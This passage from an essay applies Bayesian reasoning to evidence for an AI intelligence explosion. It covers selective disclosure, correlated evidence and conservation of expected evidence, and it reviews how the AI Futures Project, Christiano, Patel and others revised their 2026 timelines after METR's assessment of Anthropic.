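|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | 10% | 0.48 | 0.048 | 18% |
| Temporary acceleration | 30% | 0.36 | 0.108 | 41% |
| Steady growth | 60% | 0.18 | 0.108 | 41% |

The report still raises the probability of runaway growth, but by about half as much as before. Runaway growth's advantage over temporary acceleration, already small, has shrunk from 1.5 to 1.3.

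The report should also make the forecaster slightly more suspicious of the measurement. A doubled pace had a probability of 0.24 if the measurement was informative and 0.3 if it wasn't, so the chance that it is uninformative rises from 40% to about 45%. This is why it is reasonable to question a surprising result more than an expected one, as long as one doesn't dismiss every surprise.

### Selective disclosure

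A company that chooses what to publish can make weak evidence look strong without reporting anything false. Suppose it tracks five independent indicators and publishes one that shows a doubled pace, if any does. Under steady growth, each indicator has a 10% chance of showing a doubling by accident, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. Under runaway growth, where each has a 60% chance, it is 99%. The published result therefore favours runaway growth by only 2.4 to 1, whereas a doubling would favour it by 6 to 1 if the company had tracked a single indicator.

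If the company published all five and only one showed a doubling, the evidence would instead favour steady growth by more than 4 to 1, because exactly one doubling in five has a 33% chance under steady growth and about 8% under runaway growth. The same positive result can therefore count for or against an explosion, depending on the other four results, which readers may never see.

AI companies have reasons to select evidence of either fast or slow progress, since investors like rapid progress and regulators may not. METR's access to Anthropic's private data reduces this problem, but outsiders can't tell how many of the redacted indicators pointed to a different conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR asked Anthropic to report other sources of evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. It would help even more if companies announced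 in advance which indicators they would publish, and then did so regardless of the results.

### Several sources with one cause

New evidence adds little if it has the same cause as the evidence before it, as with the neighbour's umbrella in the rain example. Reasoning models drove the acceleration on all three measures where Epoch AI found one. If each measure favoured runaway growth over steady growth by 6 to 1, someone who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 216. Starting from odds of 1 to 6, they would conclude that runaway growth is 36 times as probable as steady growth. But if a single new training method explains all three results, the first makes the odds even and the other two should change them very little.

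The shared cause also matters when choosing between kinds of acceleration. If the boost from reinforcement learning is temporary, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts, all three measures reflect the same temporary acceleration.

Surveys of staff have a similar weakness. A bigger sample reduces the effect of odd answers, but it doesn't help if nearly everyone overestimates how much AI speeds up their work. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, because its own earlier research had found such answers hard to calibrate.

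Two sources that partly disagree can be more informative than several that agree. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index showed a sharper acceleration than Epoch AI's because it contains more programming and other work that AI does over many steps, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. If he is right, comparing the two shows where progress sped up, which neither index could show alone. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, since programming and multi-step work matter more for starting a feedback loop.

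### Why the lack of an explosion so far proves little

No intelligence explosion has happened yet, which should somewhat lower the probability of the hypothesis. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the hypothesis predicted an explosion by now. In Davidson's model, 64 years without AGI cut the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66 for someone who began with Laplace's rule. For someone who began at 1 in 1000, it falls only to 1 in 1064. Davidson concludes that a very low estimate for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the lack of AGI so far isn't enough to justify such an estimate.

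The same reasoning applies to the absence of an explosion. Under the hypothesis, an explosion starts only after AI can do most AI research, and people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Suppose someone with a 10% prior thought that, if the hypothesis was true, an explosion had a 5% chance of happening by 2026. Its absence would lower their estimate to about 9.5%. If they had put that chance at 80%, their estimate would fall to about 2%.

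The absence of an explosion will become stronger evidence against the hypothesis as AI takes over more of the research. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for two years and doubling times stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against a fast explosion.

### Evidence that separates the two accelerations

A series of doubling times for software efficiency would help much more than another comparison of two average rates, particularly if a company's chips and human staff stayed constant. With those inputs constant, a weak feedback loop makes the doubling times longer, but even a weak loop can shorten them if the company keeps adding both chips and staff.

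Suppose four doublings in a row each take less time than the last while inputs stay constant. A forecaster might give this a probability of 0.7 under runaway growth, 0.2 under temporary acceleration, which can begin the same way, and 0.02 under steady growth. The first worked example ended with posteriors of 25% for runaway growth, 50% for temporary acceleration and 25% for steady growth. Updating on the shorter doublings would change these to about 63%, 36% and 2%. Unlike the doubled pace, this result favours runaway growth over temporary acceleration, by 3.5 to 1.

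AI companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just to measure how much AI speeds up research, but one could give a research group a fixed amount of computing and a fixed number of people, then change only the AI they use. If each new model saved the group more time than the one before, and the group's discoveries also worked on larger models, a self-sustaining loop would look more plausible. Temporary acceleration would look more plausible if the first models helped a lot and later ones hardly at all.

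### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster can't expect future evidence to shift their estimate in a particular direction on average. The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the prior. This is called conservation of expected evidence, and it follows from Bayes' rule.

In the first worked example, the forecaster saw a 24% chance of a report that the pace had doubled, which would raise the probability of runaway growth to 25%. If no such report came (a 76% chance), that probability would fall to about 5.3%. The weighted average is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, which is 10%, the same as the prior.

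The possible fall is smaller than the possible rise because the report was unlikely in the first place. The same applies to Christiano's prediction about the Mathematical Olympiad, in which he gave a gold medal an 8% chance. If a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, then the lack of one should have lowered it to about 28%.

People break this rule easily in arguments about AI. Someone who treats faster progress as the start of an explosion can't also treat slow progress as a sign that one is coming, because then every result would raise the probability. A sceptic who dismisses rising benchmark scores because the tests are poor can't treat a plateau on the same tests as proof that AI has stopped improving. A forecaster who is sure that next year's results will make an explosion look more likely has reason to raise the estimate today.

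Before a result arrives, it helps to write down how much each possible outcome would likely change one's estimate. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the evidence someone plans to rely on could ever have counted against their view.

### Probability and stakes

How much an intelligence explosion would matter has no bearing on how likely it is. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft book chapter, follows Chalmers in arguing that a singularity would be one of the most important events in history if it happened. Similarly, a house fire would be a disaster for most families, so they buy insurance even though they know they will probably never need it.

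Preparing for an intelligence explosion can be worthwhile even if the probability of one is quite low. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss if an explosion came. On average, it would save $25 billion if the probability of an explosion is 25%, $10 billion if it is 10%, and $2 billion if it is 2%, which is still more than the programme costs. Forecasters whose estimates range from 2% to 25% should therefore all support it.

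In their 2008 debate, Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson still believed they agreed that machine intelligence was already well worth considering, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly.

The argument from stakes has limits. The programme in the example is not worthwhile if the probability is below 1%, so the exact estimate matters most to people whose estimates are close to 1%. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a made-up probability of one in a billion can seem to justify almost any expense, and the calculation then depends entirely on a number that nobody can estimate. Measures that would have large downsides if no explosion came, such as a long halt to AI research, also need a higher probability to justify them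 than measures with small downsides.

Temporary acceleration also changes this calculation. It ended up twice as probable as runaway growth in the worked example, and squeezing a few years of AI progress into one could still leave governments and companies badly unprepared. Better reporting of research inputs and doubling times would help under either kind of acceleration and would cost little if progress turned out to be steady.

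## How forecasters have revised their estimates

Since April 2025, several prominent forecasters have moved their predicted dates for automated AI research by years, some more than once. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, has published its reasons for each revision, so its record is a good case for checking whether people update on evidence as they should.

### What the dates refer to

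The group forecasts several milestones, which news reports often run together:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

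None of these is itself an intelligence explosion. A superhuman AI researcher would start a takeoff, but progress could still slow down afterward.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. But small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. When the question was about every occupation being fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

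Some forecasters separate what AI could do from what people will use it for. One forecast discussed on Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In its author's central scenario, almost ten more years still pass before AI does half of those jobs.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecast dates assume companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its members hadn't agreed on whether to account for government intervention, so the older dates aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones.

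### From 2027 to around 2030

*AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, but that was never the whole team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

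The most likely date and the median can be far apart. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. If that chance stays constant until the event occurs, the most likely month is the next one, because every later month also requires the earlier ones to pass without it. But the total chance takes 23 months to reach 50%, so someone could sincerely name next month as the most likely date and still put the median about two years away.

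In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives its central dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the change to power shortages, slow data centre construction and limited chip supply, which the new model treated in detail. In The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*, Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030".

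So the delay in the forecast came partly from new evidence and partly from a better model of old evidence. Only the first part is a Bayesian update. Correcting the model can move the date just as far, but we learn little from it about what happened in 2025.

Others drew similar lessons from that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress that the author had thought quite plausible. Progress that stays on trend can make an explosion next year less likely while making one within a decade more likely. The post acknowledges a reasonable case for raising the probability of automation by 2033, since the time-horizon trend had held up, but considers it weaker than the evidence for later dates.

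### Back towards 2027

By April 2026 the dates were getting earlier again. The table gives the medians of the three members who published forecasts:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
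| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. METR had released its newer set of tasks, and the latest models had kept to the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one.

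A rough calculation shows how much each of his changes matters. Start from an 80% horizon of one hour and count 2,000 working hours in a year. With the old settings, the horizon has to double 12.6 times at 5.5 months each, which takes 69 months. With the new ones, it has to double 11 times at four months each, which takes 44. About 19 of the 25 months saved come from the shorter doubling time and six from the lower bar. (The group's own model gives earlier dates because it lets progress speed up.)

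Opus 4.6 gave this forecast a new data point, was a reason for the shorter doubling time and was the reason for the lower bar. The changes therefore shouldn't count as separate confirmations of each other. They aren't necessarily double counting, though, since how useful a model seems in practice is different evidence from its benchmark score.

In the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. It assumes that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no speedup, grows exponentially.

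Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with a doubling time of five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
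| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The uplift figure of 1.04 is the low end of the results from METR's experiment with developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The figure of 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey. The forecast shifts by more than two and a half years depending on which figure is used, and there are good reasons, given in earlier sections, to distrust both.

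The time horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters may have subconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views.

Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for errors in the model. He had done this once before, when an older model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he preferred 2030. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

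### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, had given a superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

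They understood from METR's report that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches the calculation above. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

When a model gives a result a 4% chance and that result is then reported, the model may be wrong, the measurement may be wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. Suppose the August model was right to give a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7, with the rest on speed-ups around 1.2. Suppose also, using invented figures, that METR had a 50% chance of reaching its estimate if the true speed-up was 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was 1.2. The probability that the true speed-up was 1.7 then rises from 4% to only 17%, so someone who fully trusted the model would conclude that METR had probably overestimated.

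Lifland and colleagues decided that the model was the more likely source of the problem and listed possible errors in it, without reaching strong conclusions. This is reasonable for people who never trusted the model much. But one of their new forecasts relies too heavily on a single estimate. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, and got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher, about three months away. This treats 1.7 as exact, although METR's own range was wide. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates got later.

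Their simpler methods gave less extreme results. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, roughly its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation index gave late 2027, and extending what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Most of these inputs come from one company.

Mother Jones reported soon afterwards that OpenAI, using a metric similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. This fits the earlier suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up. It doesn't refute the AI Futures forecast, which requires only one company to reach the predicted capabilities. But the forecasters should still have moved their dates somewhat later, or at least widened their ranges, because OpenAI's result was a counterexample to their largest single reason for revising their estimates.

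### Christiano's and Patel's revisions

Paul Christiano's views have changed a lot since 2018, when he argued for a slow takeoff. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Raj summarises his reasoning in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*: automated research might then produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in the near-decade since the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

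Two months later he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he called low-confidence. His odds went from 1:1 to 2:1, so his new evidence had favoured sustained acceleration by a factor of only two, a modest update for someone whose warnings had become so urgent.

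His risk estimates rose by a similar factor. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he said the one-year risk looked more like 10% than 1%. Going from 4% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Christiano gave two main reasons for his recent change of view. AI had become much better at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR and Anthropic had reported that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. He also said his most obvious mistake over the years had been expecting things to move more slowly.

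80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces his lectures, in which he says that there is no quantitative model or reference class to turn to and that any number, including these, is a subjective opinion. That is more candid than most forecasts, but it leaves others little to check except his reasons.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a bigger change. He said while introducing a debate with Ryan Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, that he had long been sceptical of a runaway because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but that he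 now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible.

Besides METR's report and the companies' own data, Patel relies on an analogy with mathematics, where AI has gone from failing at school problems to solving famous open ones within a few years. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking good questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians mainly want understanding. He says companies can find such methods by trying a vast number of combinations of existing ideas. His example is the transformer, which a friend who works in AI argues could have been invented two years earlier.

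The analogy is a good reason to expect AI to become very useful in research. It is a weaker guide to speed, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training method takes chips and time. Christiano makes the same comparison but grants that machine learning is "messier" and faces more computing bottlenecks, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The transformer example also benefits from hindsight, because we know which combination worked but not how many others a researcher would have had to train first.

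These revisions are also less independent than they look. Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project all cite the same METR report. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of his essay, and Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. These connections don't make their arguments wrong, but someone who has already revised their estimate because of METR's report should revise it much less in response to these forecasters.

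### People who moved less

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that much of the November shift came too late, with many forecasters correcting their earlier failure to update. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace. He calls METR's report "the null METR report" because it confirmed what the published trends and the companies' employees had already indicated.

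He has a point about anyone who was sure that METR would confirm the companies' claims, since conservation of expected evidence implies that they should have barely changed their minds when it did. For others, the right size of reaction depends on how much they had trusted the companies. If METR would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, a confirmation should move someone who gave the claim a 60% chance to 87%, but someone who started at 90% only to about 98%. It was reasonable to start nearer 60%, since AI companies gain from appearing to progress quickly. It is harder to defend a model that gave the result less than a 4% chance when Anthropic's published estimates had been approaching it since September.

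Mowshowitz's forecast is slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project's. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility.

Naam did not move his estimate towards 2027. He argues that forecasters should stop extrapolating from benchmarks now that companies publish data on real work, and he calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete by more than a hundredfold. If that length doubles every four months, an error of that size delays the forecast by only a little over two years, so his disagreement with the AI Futures Project rests mostly on his claim that the gap is widening.

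In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, recorded in 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said that "intelligence explosion" was not a very useful concept. They compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when many other changes mattered as much as power. Faster research at Anthropic is weak evidence against this view, because the view is mainly about how much else has to change before the economy does.

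### Who has been too slow and who too fast

Cautious forecasters have often underestimated progress on measures of AI capability. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Yudkowsky's rough guess was more accurate than either group's forecast.

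One wrong input can make a well-built model err in the same direction. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson predicted spending on AI and the price of computing quite well. But they assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one paper about a single image recognition task.

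*AI 2027* has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its authors first estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August 2026 they raised this to 70–90%. A critic quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmarks and data centres, and that uplift, which matters most for a feedback loop, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes apparently hadn't happened.

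In November, based on METR's figures, the AI-driven speed-up went from well behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. A grade that changes this much in three months depends heavily on the grader's choice of measure, and the forecasters graded themselves. Nobody can yet score the most important forecasts because no Automated Coder or superhuman researcher exists.

### Responsive or unstable

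Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to 2028, then to around 2030, then back through 2028 to 2027. A forecaster who only ever moved in one direction would be more suspect, because anyone could have predicted the next revision and made it early. Critics could still see the reversals as evidence that the forecasts have little value.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much forecasters should revise their probabilities. If a well-calibrated forecaster initially gives an event probability p, the squares of all later changes should add up to no more than p × (1 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, the limit is 0.25. Someone who swings from 50% to 20% and back three times has a total of 0.54, more than twice the limit, and is probably overreacting to noise, though a well-calibrated forecaster can also exceed the limit by chance.

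Lifland's August forecast gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies perhaps 20% by the end of 2027. His November forecast implies more than 50% by the end of 2027, because it puts even a superhuman researcher in that year. The squared change is at least 0.09, over half of the 0.16 limit on total squared changes for a forecast that starts at 20%. One such jump is consistent with good calibration, but a return to 20% in the spring would take the total past that limit.

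Medians make revisions look more dramatic than they are. The 80% range in Lifland's August forecast ran from June 2027 to October 2070. With probability spread that thinly over later decades, a shift of a few percentage points can move the median by years. The August range already included his new date.

The changes of direction also mostly followed the evidence. Dates moved later after a disappointing 2025 and earlier after the strong models of early 2026. The August update is harder to defend, because its authors reported feeling somewhat more confident less than three months before a result their model had almost ruled out. Wider ranges in August would have made the November revision smaller.
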